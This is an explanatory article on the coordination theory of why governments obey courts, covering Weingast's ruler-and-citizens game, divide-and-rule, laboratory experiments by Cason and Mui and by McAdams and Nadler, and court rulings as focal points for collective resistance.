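# Court rulings as focal points for coordinated public resistance to rulers

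## Why a ruler might obey a court that commands no force

Courts in most constitutional democracies can rule that a government has broken the constitution, and governments normally comply even though courts have no army, no police force of their own and no power to tax. Scholars of law and politics have offered several explanations, including the coordination account, which is based on what citizens learn from a ruling. Many people would resist an abuse of power only if they expected others to join them. When a court publicly rules that the government has overstepped its powers, they all learn this at the same time, and each can see that the others have learned it too. A government that foresees their joint resistance has a reason to give way before it starts.

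In this account, a ruler is any person or body that holds executive power and might exceed its limits, such as a king, a president, or a cabinet with a parliamentary majority. A transgression is an act by the ruler that exceeds those limits or violates a group's rights.

### Judgment without sword or purse

Alexander Hamilton gave the classic statement of the puzzle in *The Federalist 78* (28 May 1788), an essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. He wrote that the executive "holds the sword of the community" and the legislature commands the purse. The judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and it depends on the executive even to carry out its judgments.

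Critics of the Constitution objected to giving judges permanent tenure, and Hamilton replied that so weak a branch could never endanger the liberty of the people. But he also said judges had a duty to void every act that contradicts the constitution, since otherwise the rights it reserves "would amount to nothing". The weakest branch therefore has to hold the two stronger ones to their limits, while relying on one of them, the executive, to enforce its rulings. Hamilton's remedy was permanent tenure, which makes judges freer to rule against a government but does not make the government comply.

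Governments sometimes comply with court rulings even when doing so badly harms them. In 1974 a special prosecutor investigating the cover-up of the Watergate burglary demanded tape recordings of President Richard Nixon's conversations in the Oval Office, and Nixon refused. His lawyer at first equivocated about whether he would accept an order from the Supreme Court, according to *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*. On 24 July the Court ruled unanimously that he had to surrender the tapes. Nixon did so, even though he was commander-in-chief and the federal marshals who enforce court orders answered to his own Attorney General. On one of the tapes he approved a plan to obstruct the FBI's investigation, and he resigned on 9 August.

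United States v. Nixon is a dramatic example of a president obeying a court, but it doesn't settle why he obeyed. The House of Representatives was already considering impeachment, and open defiance might have ended his presidency sooner. His obedience is consistent with almost any theory of why rulers obey courts.

Governments do not always obey courts, and an explanation of why they obey has to allow for the cases in which they don't. Georg Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* distinguishes announcing a decision from implementing it, which usually requires the cooperation of other officials, often those who lost the case. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down the one-house legislative veto, which let a single chamber of Congress cancel an executive agency's decision. Congress removed the veto from some statutes, but by the end of 1992 it had passed more than 200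 new statutes containing a legislative veto. In August 1995 the German constitutional court ruled against a Bavarian regulation that required a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. The Bavarian premier vowed that the crucifixes would stay, and more than 30,000 people demonstrated in Munich against the ruling. In December the Bavarian parliament passed a new law that still put a cross in every classroom, with a vague compromise procedure for parents who objected.

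Rulers' frequent compliance is also less impressive than it looks, because courts choose which confrontations to risk. The *Texas Law Review* article argues that American courts usually speak with authority because they usually confine themselves to rulings that are politically acceptable at the time. In its thought experiment, the Supreme Court orders the President to invade Iran on the ground that national security requires it. The President would refuse, and hopefully Congress and the public would side with him. If that's right, the force of a ruling depends a good deal on whether observers think the court had the authority to make it.

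### Coordination games and free riders

In a coordination game, each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose, and more than one outcome is stable. An outcome is stable if nobody gains by changing course alone. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. It is stable for everybody to keep right or for everybody to keep left, and each driver only wants to make the same choice as oncoming drivers.

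Joining resistance to a ruler is dangerous if too few others join. A similar everyday case is a car stuck in mud that three people can move only if all three push. Suppose pushing takes each person 1 unit of effort and a freed car is worth 3 units to each of them.

It's easy to confuse this with the free-rider problem, in which each person does better by leaving the work to others, whatever the others do. Take three flatmates and a dirty kitchen. Each flatmate who cleans bears a cost of 1 and produces a benefit of 0.6 for every member of the household, including the cleaner. The figures are invented, but they bring out the difference:

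| How many of the other two join in | Car: you push | Car: you don't | Kitchen: you clean | Kitchen: you don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| One | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In the kitchen, cleaning leaves you 0.4 worse off in every row, so the only stable outcome is that nobody cleans, even though all three people would get 0.8 instead of 0 if everybody did. With the car, pushing leaves you worse off in the first two rows and better off in the third. This makes both everyone pushing and no one pushing stable, and a group can get stuck with no one pushing even though every member would prefer that everyone pushed.

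Let *p* be your estimate of the probability that both of the others will push. Pushing gives you 3*p* − 1 on average and standing aside gives you 0, so you should push if *p* is greater than one third. Anything that raises your estimate from one in five to one in two, for example, changes what you do, even if nobody pays or threatens you. In the kitchen, no value of *p* would change what you do, and only a reward, a punishment or a change of heart would get it clean.

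A court that controls neither force nor money can't reward people who resist a ruler or punish those who stay at home. It can change what people expect of one another, but that helps only if people are willing to resist when they expect enough others to join them. One marcher more or less in a crowd of a million changes nothing, so in any mass protest each citizen still has some reason to leave the effort to others. Expectations work better where the parties are few and large, such as trade unions, regions or coalition partners, since the ruler would feel the loss of any one of them.

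### Focal points and common knowledge

People who want to coordinate still have to work out what to coordinate on. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking a group of people in New Haven, Connecticut, how they would meet a stranger in New York on a given day, with no agreed time or place and no way to communicate. Any of thousands of street corners would have worked if both people chose it, yet a majority of respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

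The booth is a focal point, the option people converge on because each expects the others to notice it. It needn't be the best option. Its prominence also depends on who is looking. Trains from New Haven run into Grand Central, so people from another town might well have converged on another place, or on none.

Citizens who want to hold a ruler to limits similarly have many places to draw the line. One person would draw it at detention without trial, another at a postponed election, a third at a new tax. If each reacts only when the ruler crosses their own line, the reactions come at different times and the ruler can survive each one. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe a family of theories that treat law as the focal point, with legal institutions announcing one of the several stable outcomes that citizens could settle on.

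A focal point works only if people can count on one another to have seen it. Imagine an office where the manager has been padding his expenses and each of his twelve employees has found a false receipt. If one employee complains, the manager will fire her, but if they all complain, he will have to go. None of them knows that the others know, so each expects to stand alone and says nothing. Then somebody reads out an auditor's letter at a staff meeting. The employees learn nothing new about the expenses, but each now knows that the other eleven know, because they all heard the letter together.

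The fact has become common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The second and third steps matter too. Suppose Anna will complain only if she expects Ben to. She has to believe that Ben knows about the receipts. But Ben is in the same position as Anna, so she also has to believe that Ben thinks she knows. A doubt at any step can be enough to keep both of them silent. Real people don't reason through these steps one by one, and they don't need to when they witness an event together.

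### From Schelling to the courts

The political philosopher Russell Hardin brought Schelling's idea into constitutional theory with his 1989 essay "Why a Constitution?" Hardin rejected philosophers' long-standing description of constitutions as contracts, because a contract is an exchange that an outside authority enforces, and a constitution has no such authority. He thought a constitution was more like the convention of driving on the right. As Daniel Farber (1990) explains in his review of *The Federalist Papers and the New Institutionalism*, people keep to it because having some common scheme suits them and moving everybody to a new one is hard. Peter Ordeshook, in *Constitutional stability*, credited Hardin with a more satisfying view of how constitutions become self-enforcing, meaning that those with the power to break them comply because they expect to lose by breaking them. Barry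 Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, built the idea into a formal game in which citizens must coordinate to police a ruler. In 2009 the legal scholar David Law extended the reasoning to courts, whose public rulings could give citizens the signal to coordinate.

Hardin and Weingast use coordination to explain different things. Hardin mostly wanted to explain why people put up with the system they have. He returned to this theme in *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014), where he called the founding of a constitution "a massive act of coordination" and argued that acquiescing in its rules usually serves our interests better than trying to change them. Galligan and Versteeg (2013), in *Social and Political Foundations of Constitutions*, point out that people acquiesce in plenty of governments that are neither liberal nor democratic. Coordination alone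 therefore does not limit government. A population can be coordinated on obedience, in which case each person who thinks of resisting will expect to be alone. Weingast needs the more demanding claim that citizens can coordinate on a limit, so that when a ruler transgresses it, they challenge the ruler by withdrawing their support at some personal sacrifice.

Farber also thought Hardin distinguished too sharply between contracts and conventions, since many long-term contracts share the features that Hardin ascribed to conventions. This does not undermine the coordination account, which needs only the premise that nobody outside the constitution will enforce it.

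### Other reasons to obey

Four other explanations compete with this one. The simplest is habit, meaning that officials and citizens comply because they always have. David Hume, quoted by Galligan and Versteeg, marvelled at "the easiness with which the many are governed by the few". A second is legitimacy, the belief that the court has the right to decide, even if one disagrees with the decision. Lawyers tend to stress penalties, since an official who ignores a court order may face fines or prison for contempt. Political scientists often point to electoral self-interest, because politicians who may lose the next election have reason to keep a strong court that can protect them in opposition.

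Each of these explanations is partly convincing but incomplete. Habit fits quiet times better than a confrontation such as Nixon's, in which the president's lawyer openly wavered. Penalties work against a junior official, but using them against the head of the executive raises Hamilton's problem again, because the people who would have to collect the fine or make the arrest work for him. Hadfield and Weingast similarly complain that some theories of law assume an authority able to punish and others assume a taste for fairness or for following rules, without explaining where either comes from. Galligan and Versteeg use electoral self-interest to explain why politicians agree to judicial review when they write a constitution. It can explain obedience years later only if the government still expects to face, and possibly lose, a fair election.

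The coordination account assumes less than the other explanations, requiring only that citizens object to the ruler's transgression and expect others to join them in resisting it. Neither they nor the ruler need respect the court. In practice, the account is hardest to distinguish from the legitimacy account, because people also expect others to rally behind a court they respect, and under either theory citizens must hear of a ruling before they can act on it. The theories differ on whether a citizen's willingness to protest depends on what she expects others to do. Suppose a woman learns of a ruling against the government and has reason to think that hardly anyone else has heard of it. If respect for the court moves her, she should be as ready to protest as if the whole country knew, but under the coordination account she would stay at home because she expects few others to join her.

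## The game between a ruler and divided citizens

Weingast's game has three players, a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and either respects both groups' rights or transgresses. Both groups see what the ruler did, and each then chooses to challenge or acquiesce without knowing what the other will choose. If both challenge, the transgression fails and the ruler loses power. If only one group or neither challenges, the transgression succeeds. A and B can stand for parties, regions, religions or classes, so long as the ruler can survive losing either group's support but not both.

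In a numerical example of the game, each group gets a payoff of 8 when the ruler respects its rights. A transgression reduces the payoff of each group it targets by 3, and a group that challenges the ruler reduces its own payoff by 1 whether or not the challenge succeeds.

### A transgression against both groups

Suppose the ruler transgresses against both A and B. If both challenge, each keeps its 8 but loses 1 by challenging, which leaves 7. If both acquiesce, each has 5. A group that challenges alone has only 4, because it loses 1 by challenging and still loses the 3 from the transgression.

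This game has the same structure as the stuck car example, but with two people instead of three. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will challenge. Challenging gives A an average payoff of 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*, while acquiescing gives it 5 whatever B does. A should therefore challenge if *p* is above 1/3.

The threshold is the cost of a challenge divided by the loss from the transgression, so more serious abuses are easier to resist. If the ruler took 6 from each group, a one-in-six chance that the other group would join would be enough. If the ruler took only 1.5, each group would need a two-thirds chance. A ruler who took less than 1 at a time would give neither group a reason to resist, at least if the groups considered only the latest loss.

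As long as the ruler must transgress against both groups or neither, the game has two stable outcomes (leaving aside those in which players choose at random). In one, both groups would challenge a transgression, so the ruler, foreseeing this, leaves them alone. In the other, each group expects the other to acquiesce, and the ruler takes 3 from both. The players' expectations differ between the two outcomes, but the ruler's character and the citizens' values can be the same.

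### Divide and rule

A cleverer ruler takes 3 from A, passes 1 of it to B and keeps 2. The groups then face these payoffs:

| | B challenges | B acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| A challenges | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 4, B gets 9 |
| A acquiesces | A gets 5, B gets 8 | A gets 5, B gets 9 |

B gets 9 by acquiescing, whatever A does, and 7 or 8 by challenging. In a single round, B therefore never helps A, however likely B thinks A is to challenge. A can predict this, so A acquiesces too. Even if the ruler kept all 3 and paid B no bribe, B would get 8 by acquiescing and only 7 by joining a successful challenge.

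Divide and rule also eliminates the good outcome of the simpler game, in which the ruler respects everyone's rights. A ruler who expects A and B to stand together against a general attack can always do better by attacking just one of them. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) analyses a version of the game with payoffs based on Weingast's work, and lists three equilibria for a single round. The ruler exploits both groups, only A, or only B, and in each case both groups acquiesce.

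### What repetition can and can't do

In Weingast's solution, the ruler and citizens interact repeatedly, so a group that abandons its neighbour in one round may need that neighbour's help in a later one. B weighs this future need by its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit that arrives in the next round. A group with a δ of 0.9 is patient, while one with a δ of 0.1 gives little weight to the future.

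Cason and Mui describe an equilibrium, proposed by Weingast, in which each group challenges any transgression by the ruler, even one that hurts only the other group, as long as the other group has always done the same. If one group ever fails to do so, the other acquiesces to every later transgression, and the ruler exploits both.

Take the round in which the ruler robs A and bribes B, and suppose A challenges. If B helps, it gets 7 now and 8 in every later round, because the ruler (or a successor) has learned that the groups stand together. If B refuses, it gets 9 now and 5 in every later round. Adding up the discounted payoffs gives:

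- Help: 7 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 7 + 8δ/(1 − δ)
- Refuse: 9 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 9 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

B does at least as well by helping as by refusing if 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2. Multiplying out gives 3δ ≥ 2 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 0.4. Without the bribe, B gains only 1 by refusing, so the condition becomes 3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 and δ need only be at least 0.25.

B must be more patient to refuse a bigger bribe, but the ruler can only pay for the bribe out of what A loses. In this example, even if the ruler gave all 3 to B and kept nothing, the bribe wouldn't work if B's δ were above 4/7, or about 0.57.

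The threat against B is an equilibrium because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Once the groups have stopped helping each other, a group that challenges the ruler alone gets 4 instead of 5. But the punishment hurts A as much as B, and real groups might well prefer to reconcile. If B expects A to forgive it, the threat is much less of a deterrent.

No matter how patient the groups are, it is also an equilibrium for the ruler to rob A forever while B takes a share. A family of results known as folk theorems shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a huge range of outcomes, fair and unfair. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in a draft titled *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, obtain a result of this kind for a central government and its member states, where any division of the gains between them can last. They treat a constitution as a way to settle which division the players will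 expect. Repetition therefore makes it possible for citizens to police the ruler, but something else has to bring them to the equilibrium in which they do.

Cason and Mui add a problem that Weingast's analysis left out. Repeating the game lets citizens punish one another for disloyalty, but it also lets the ruler retaliate against those who support each other. If B sides with A this year, the ruler can make B the victim next year and offer the bribe to A. Even if B would gladly give up its bribe to see A treated fairly, it has to consider whether A would return the favour. If A is likely to take the bribe, B may do better to keep quiet.

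### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had people play the game for money. Their first experiments, reported in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (2007), covered only single-round play, and the 2012 paper added repeated play. The combined data come from 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia.

Each game had one ruler and two citizens. The instructions didn't mention rulers or resistance. "Person 1" chose one of four squares of payoffs, and the other two then chose X or Y. With no transgression, the ruler got 6 and each citizen 8. A successful transgression took 6 from each victim, of which the ruler gained 3 and the other 3 was lost. A ruler who attacked only one citizen passed 1 of the 3 gained to the other citizen. A citizen who challenged lost 1, and a joint challenge left the ruler with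 nothing. Successfully attacking one citizen therefore gave the ruler 8, so on average it was better for the ruler than leaving both alone if the chance of a joint challenge was below one in four.

In the single-round version, the experimenters reshuffled the trios after every round. In the repeated versions, a trio stayed together for 50 rounds, for 8 rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half the conditions, the two citizens could send each other a message before choosing, saying only whether they intended to challenge. The message wasn't binding, and the ruler couldn't see it.

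The table gives the average rates after the first 20 rounds of each session. The "both challenge" columns count only attacks on a single citizen.

| How long a trio stayed together | Both challenge, no messages | Both challenge, messages | Ruler transgresses, no messages | Ruler transgresses, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 7.1% | 14.8% | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| 8 rounds | 8.4% | 16.0% | 79.8% | 60.1% |
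| 50 rounds | 14.0% | 22.4% | 67.4% | 44.3% |
| Until the die came up 8 | 9.5% | 26.9% | 87.9% | 53.2% |

The table omits attacks on both citizens at once because rulers soon gave them up. In the first ten rounds, joint challenges defeated 69% of such attacks. After that, 95.5% of all transgressions were of the divide-and-rule kind. Two citizens with the same grievance coordinated quite well, even when they couldn't talk, but bribing one of them defeated their resistance.

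Still, the bribe worked less reliably than the theory predicts for selfish players. Depending on the condition, beneficiaries challenged roughly 10% to 30% of the time, and victims 30% to 60%. A selfish beneficiary would never challenge in the single-round game. Evidently some people will pay to stop an injustice that profits them, so messages can convey a willingness to challenge. Cason and Mui report that Rigdon and Smith, in a separate experiment published in 2010, also found that communication reduced transgression.

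Repetition alone deterred rulers much less than one might hope. The game that ended on the roll of a die comes closest to Weingast's endless one. Its seven-in-eight chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.875, well above the 0.25 that B needs for helping A to be worthwhile with these payoffs. Rulers still transgressed 88% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from the single-round rate. I would therefore read the 0.4 threshold derived above as a condition for resistance to be possible, but a poor predictor of whether it will happen.

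Resistance was harder partly because the ruler could remember who had challenged. In nine of the 8-round games that rulers went on to dominate, only the beneficiary challenged in the first round, and in eight of those nine the ruler made that person the next victim. To test whether fear of this kept beneficiaries from challenging, Cason and Mui ran extra sessions in which they swapped the two citizens' labels at random every round, so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted. Beneficiaries then challenged 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint challenges rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

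Messages reduced transgression in every version of the game, though the effect was only marginally significant in the 8-round version. The beneficiary's message mattered most. Joint resistance followed less than 4% of the time when only the victim announced an intention to challenge, but between 48% and 70% of the time when both the victim and the beneficiary did. This makes sense, since everybody expects the victim to object but doesn't know whether anyone else will.

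Even so, the average rate of joint challenge exceeded one in four, the point at which attacking a single citizen stops being profitable, in only one of the eight conditions. Results also varied widely between sessions with identical rules. Where trios stayed together for 50 rounds and citizens could exchange messages, rulers transgressed 10% of the time in one session and 94% in another. That is roughly what one would expect of a game with several stable outcomes. The stakes were small, since most of the Purdue students took home between $25 and $40 and nobody risked prison. The citizens were also helped by the ruler's inability to read their messages, a protection that real governments work hard to remove. Cason and Mui mention China's requirement that microblog users register under their real names.

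### Free-riding inside the groups

Each citizen in these experiments is one person, who can decide to challenge the ruler and then do it. A trade union or a religious minority has to get thousands of people to act, so it faces a free-rider problem among its own members. The model leaves this problem out by treating each group as a single player.

De Figueiredo and Weingast's draft helps to show how serious this is. It borrows a model in which each of *n* members can pay 1 into a common effort, the total grows by a factor θ, and all members share the result equally. If everyone stops contributing for good after a single member shirks, cooperation can last only if

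δ ≥ (*n* − θ) / (θ(*n* − 1)).

With θ at 1.5, two members need a discount factor of 0.33 and ten members need 0.63. The requirement never exceeds 0.67, however many members there are, so size alone is less of an obstacle than one might think. But the formula assumes that every member can see whether every other member has contributed, and that one shirker among a million is enough to end cooperation. Neither assumption is plausible for a large population. De Figueiredo and Weingast themselves note that cooperation gets harder when members can't identify who shirked.

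A later experiment, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), replaced every player with a group and found the same rates of resistance and of divide-and-rule transgression as with individuals. This gives some support for treating a group as a single player when its members decide together, but it doesn't show what happens when each member must decide separately whether to join a protest. The model is more plausible where a group has leaders who can commit it, such as a party that can bring down a coalition or a union that can pay its members to strike.

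### Where to draw the line

In the laboratory, everyone could tell from the payoffs whether the ruler had transgressed. Outside it, A and B often disagree about what their rights are. Suppose A are landowners, B are their tenants, and the ruler confiscates an estate without compensation. The landowners see this as a clear violation of their rights, but to the tenants it is a long-overdue reform.

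Such a disagreement undermines cooperation in the repeated game. The groups protect each other only if each challenges the transgressions that hurt the other, so they need a shared list of what counts as a transgression. If the tenants stay at home because they see nothing wrong, the landowners will take it as a betrayal and stay at home when the ruler bans the tenants' association. Both groups might prefer almost any common list to none, but each has a reason to hold out for the list that protects it best, and the ruler has good reason to prolong the disagreement. Mittal and Weingast (2010), in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, consider spontaneous coordination nearly impossible under these conditions.

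Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which fits it fairly well. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, the party that had tried to exclude his Catholic brother James from the throne. He recalled the charters of the boroughs that elected most of the House of Commons and reissued them on terms that favoured the rival Tories. The Tories went along because they benefited. James became king in 1685 and soon fell out with them over his appointment of Catholic army officers. He dismissed Tories from local office and remodelled the boroughs again, this time at their expense. In the game's terms, he switched victims after the beneficiary objected, but before he had secured a new ally strong enough to keep him in power. In June 1688 a group that included both Whigs and Tories invited William of Orange to intervene, and James fled that December.

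The settlement that followed matters as much to the theory as the revolt does. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a monarch could not do, such as suspending laws, raising money or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about a great deal, including whether subjects could ever depose a king, but they now had a common list of limits. William also brought an army, so the revolt doesn't show that the two parties could have removed James by withdrawing their support alone, and a single well-chosen case is weak evidence anyway.

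The Declaration was an elite pact, a bargain in which the leaders of rival groups agree on limits that each will respect when in power. Weingast used the model to explain why such pacts sometimes hold. In the model, a pact holds only if each side keeps its own promises and is also ready to defend the clauses that protect the other side, since a ruler will try to break those first. One case he drew on was Venezuela, which the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl had studied. In October 1958, about nine months after the fall of a military dictatorship, the leaders of three Venezuelan parties signed the Pact of Punto Fijo. They promised to respect the result of the coming election and to defend the winner against a coup. They left out the Communists, so the pact gave them no claim on the other parties' help.

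Mittal and Weingast generalise from this to conditions that a lasting constitution must meet. Their *limit condition* is that the constitution must lower the stakes of politics by protecting what those with the power to overthrow it value most. People who fear losing everything to an elected government may support a coup, as Mittal and Weingast think happened in Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973. Their *consensus condition* is that citizens must be able to act together against officials who break the rules, so they need focal points to know when to act. Those focal points must also lead to results that most people think are beneficial, or nobody will defend them.

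The two conditions depend on each other. Limits on a ruler calm people's fears only if citizens will enforce them, and citizens will take that risk only if the limits protect something they care about. In terms of the earlier numbers, a good constitution limits what a group loses when its opponents govern lawfully, while ensuring that the group would lose a lot if they stopped doing so.

The theory so far explains why citizens need a line, but not where they will get one. An account of how coordination protects rights is of little use if the coordination must already exist. Hadfield and Weingast argue that ordinary people can punish wrongdoing together only if they share a scheme for deciding what deserves punishment, and that an institution able to spell out the scheme must be stable, open and clear. They admit that they can't yet say how to build such an order where none exists. Mittal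 and Weingast also concede that too little is known about how focal points arise, although rival elites often create them by making pacts in a crisis.

Pacts of this kind are rare, and their drafters can't foresee every dispute. The Declaration of Rights, for example, couldn't settle whether Parliament had consented to a tax on a new kind of trade if the statute was ambiguous. Mittal and Weingast therefore add a condition of *adaptive efficiency*, the capacity to adjust institutions when circumstances change without losing the limits or the consensus behind them. Legislatures make many of these adjustments by passing new laws, but a legislature may be the transgressor, or the ruler may control it. Citizens would then need someone else, perhaps a court, to say whether the latest act violates the agreed limits.

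## What a court ruling adds to a written constitution

In *A Theory of Judicial Power and Judicial Review* (*Georgetown Law Journal*, 2009), David Law argued that governments obey courts because courts can tell citizens when a government has broken the agreed limits. He thought that judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws and official acts that conflict with the constitution, helps the people keep politicians under control. Many constitutional scholars instead regard it as undemocratic because it lets unelected judges overrule elected politicians.

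### The alarm and the signal

Law treats the people as an employer and the government as their agent, with the constitution as the terms of employment. An agent's interests can differ from its employer's, and a government may take more power than the people gave it or use that power against them. The people can dismiss a government that does this, but first they have to know about its abuses and expect one another to act.

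People can learn from a court's rulings, reliably and with little effort, whether the government has exceeded its powers, so they do not have to monitor it constantly themselves. A ruling is also a highly public signal to act together, and Law thinks governments obey courts because they fear the public response a ruling could set off.

The argument depends on conditions that don't hold everywhere. If soldiers will fire on any crowd, the people may be unable to remove the government however well they coordinate. If the government has packed the court, people learn nothing when the judges rule in its favor. And a group that benefits from the transgression may still acquiesce, as B does in a single round of Weingast's game.

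A real ruling usually provides both the alarm and the signal, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose a president announces on live television that he is postponing next month's election because of unrest. Nearly everyone watches, and everyone knows that nearly everyone watched, so there is no alarm left to raise. But people may disagree about whether the constitution allows a postponement in an emergency. Even those who are sure it doesn't may wonder how many others agree, and whether to resist tonight, on the day the polls should have opened, or never. If the court rules on Thursday that the postponement is unconstitutional, people learn nothing new about what the president did, but they get a shared answer to whether he violated the constitution and a shared moment at which to react.

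Suppose the president has been secretly tapping citizens' phones. The judges find out and mail a sealed copy of their ruling to every household, with no hint that anyone else has received one. Every citizen now knows about the transgression, but nobody knows that the others know, as with the office workers and their false receipts. In the game between the ruler and the two groups, A would learn of its loss from the letters, but they would do little to raise its estimate of B's willingness to challenge above the one-third threshold.

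A court's alarm is most useful when a government acts in secret, and journalists, auditors and opposition parties can raise it too. But many famous confrontations concern acts that everyone could see. Nixon openly refused to hand over the tapes, and the Bavarian premier publicly promised to keep the crucifixes. In cases like these, Law's explanation of why governments obey has to rest on coordination.

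### Why a ruling can be focal where a text or a newspaper isn't

Hadfield and Weingast ask what a third party must be like to coordinate people's punishment of a wrongdoer. Their model has two buyers who deal repeatedly with one seller, and no ruler. The seller can sometimes gain by doing something that harms a buyer. A one-period boycott deters this only if both buyers join. The buyers can't talk to each other, and each has a private view of what counts as a breach of contract. They need someone to classify the seller's acts as breaches or non-breaches, and it must be common knowledge that both buyers follow that classification.

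Suppose one of the buyers has just seen the seller do something doubtful and is deciding whether to boycott. She needs a public answer on whether the act was wrong, or she can't tell how the other buyer will judge it. The answer has to be yes or no, because she must either trade or not trade, and she couldn't decide based on a finding that the seller was somewhat at fault. It must also be the only answer. Every set of rules has gaps and contradictions, so Hadfield and Weingast think there must be a recognised way to settle doubtful cases for good, which they call authoritative stewardship. A court can provide it, and in medieval Iceland an official called the Law Speaker did.

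The remaining attributes on their list concern the future. A buyer who joins a boycott gives something up today, and she recovers the loss only if the arrangement protects her later, quite possibly in circumstances that nobody else has thought of. She therefore wants rules that are stable, apply to future conduct, and are general enough for her to work out how they would cover a new case. She also wants decisions to match the announced rules. The person who decides should be neutral, since private interests make decisions hard to predict, and should hear her evidence and arguments. Reasons should be public so that both buyers can revise their predictions in the same way.

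A written constitution has several of these attributes, but its text can't settle disputes over its own meaning. If it allows elections to wait "in time of war", readers will differ over whether a border skirmish is a war. The leader of the opposition can give a clear answer, but she would probably have given the same one whatever the text said, so the government's supporters have no reason to adopt it. A newspaper may be more neutral, but there are many newspapers, and none has final authority. A supreme court's ruling is public and final, comes with reasons, and usually ends in a yes or no.

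Even small doubts about what a ruling means can make coordinated resistance much less likely. Suppose ten groups must act together, and each independently has a 90% chance of reading the ruling correctly. The chance that all ten read it correctly is only about 35%. Hadfield and Weingast argue more generally that each buyer in their model must be confident about the other's reading as well as her own, so the system can tolerate much less ambiguity than a single decision-maker could.

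Courts often fall short of the list, sometimes on purpose. Epstein and Knight, in *Efficacious judging on apex courts*, describe vague opinions as one method judges use when they fear resistance. People can easily tell when a government is disobeying a clear ruling, which raises the pressure on it to comply. But if the government is going to disobey anyway, a clear ruling exposes the court's weakness. In 1955, a year after declaring racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional, the US Supreme Court left open exactly what school officials had to do about it. A court that protects itself this way makes its ruling less useful as a focal point.

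Clarity alone isn't enough. A dictator who issued consistent orders would also give people something to coordinate on, and Hadfield and Weingast criticise earlier focal-point theories because they offer no way to distinguish this from the rule of law. In their model the boycott fails if either buyer stays out, so each buyer must find that the shared list protects her interests often enough to make joining worthwhile. They call this universality, but it extends only to those whose help the punishment requires, so a minority whose support the ruler doesn't need has no such guarantee.

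### Announcements in the laboratory

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, examined whether people follow a third party's announcement when the third party can't reward or punish them. They used a hawk-dove game, a model of disputes in which two people want the same thing but would each rather give it up than fight over it. Both players choose at the same time between an aggressive move, Hawk, and a yielding one, Dove. These were the payoffs in dollars, although the players saw only neutral labels:

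| | The other plays Dove | The other plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| You play Dove | 1 | 0 |
| You play Hawk | 2 | −1 |

The game has two stable outcomes (again leaving random choices aside). In each, one player takes the prize and the other yields. Let *q* be your estimate of the probability that the other player will play Hawk. Dove gives you 1 − *q* on average and Hawk gives you 2(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 2 − 3*q*, so you do better by yielding if *q* is above one half. An announcement that the other player should take the prize might raise *q* above one half. You would then do best to comply, even though you would have much preferred the opposite announcement.

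The experiment involved 103 undergraduates in groups of 10 to 14, who played about nine rounds, each time against a new anonymous opponent. Some groups heard no announcement. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round, and it pointed to one of the two stable outcomes. In the remaining groups, a student leader wrote a recommendation on the blackboard. Some leaders were chosen by random draw and others for scoring well on a quiz about a recent election. The experimenters secretly told the leaders what to write, so that their messages followed the same sequence as the spinner's. All the players knew they could ignore the announcements.

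Players who heard no announcement made the choice the spinner would have recommended 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Players who heard an announcement made the recommended choice 65% of the time when it came from a spinner, 74% when it came from a randomly chosen leader and 76% when it came from a leader who had won a quiz. All three effects were statistically significant, but the only significant difference among the three was between the quiz winner and the spinner. The announcements worked about equally well whether they favoured a player or called on him to yield. In a questionnaire afterwards, players tended to think it fair for an opponent to play Hawk only if the announcement had recommended it, even though the recommendation might have come from a spinner.

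This is good evidence that an announcement nobody enforces can settle a dispute, even when the announcer has little or no authority. But each condition had only two groups, and the stakes were a few dollars. Obeying was also fairly easy, because a player who yields as recommended to an opponent playing Hawk saves himself a dollar. A citizen who challenges a ruler because of a court's ruling makes a sacrifice up front and gains nothing if the others stay at home.

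McAdams and Nadler describe an earlier experiment, by Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter, that more closely resembles the citizens' problem. Everyone did best if all players chose R, but choosing R was risky because others might choose L. In one version, the experimenters raised the payoff for L by 20 cents and announced that anyone who chose it would face a 10% chance of a 200-cent punishment. These changes cancel out on average, yet significantly more players chose R. The label "punished" may have led players to expect others to choose R, but McAdams and Nadler point out that players may also have disliked the gamble or wanted to please the experimenters.

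Another experiment they discuss doesn't fit well with the story of the sealed letters. Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher let players in a game of partly conflicting interests receive private advice from a player in the previous round. The advice strongly influenced them, although it wasn't common knowledge. The advisers earned more when their successors did well and could explain their reasoning, so the players may simply have trusted them. Still, private messages can apparently change behaviour more than a strict reading of the theory suggests.

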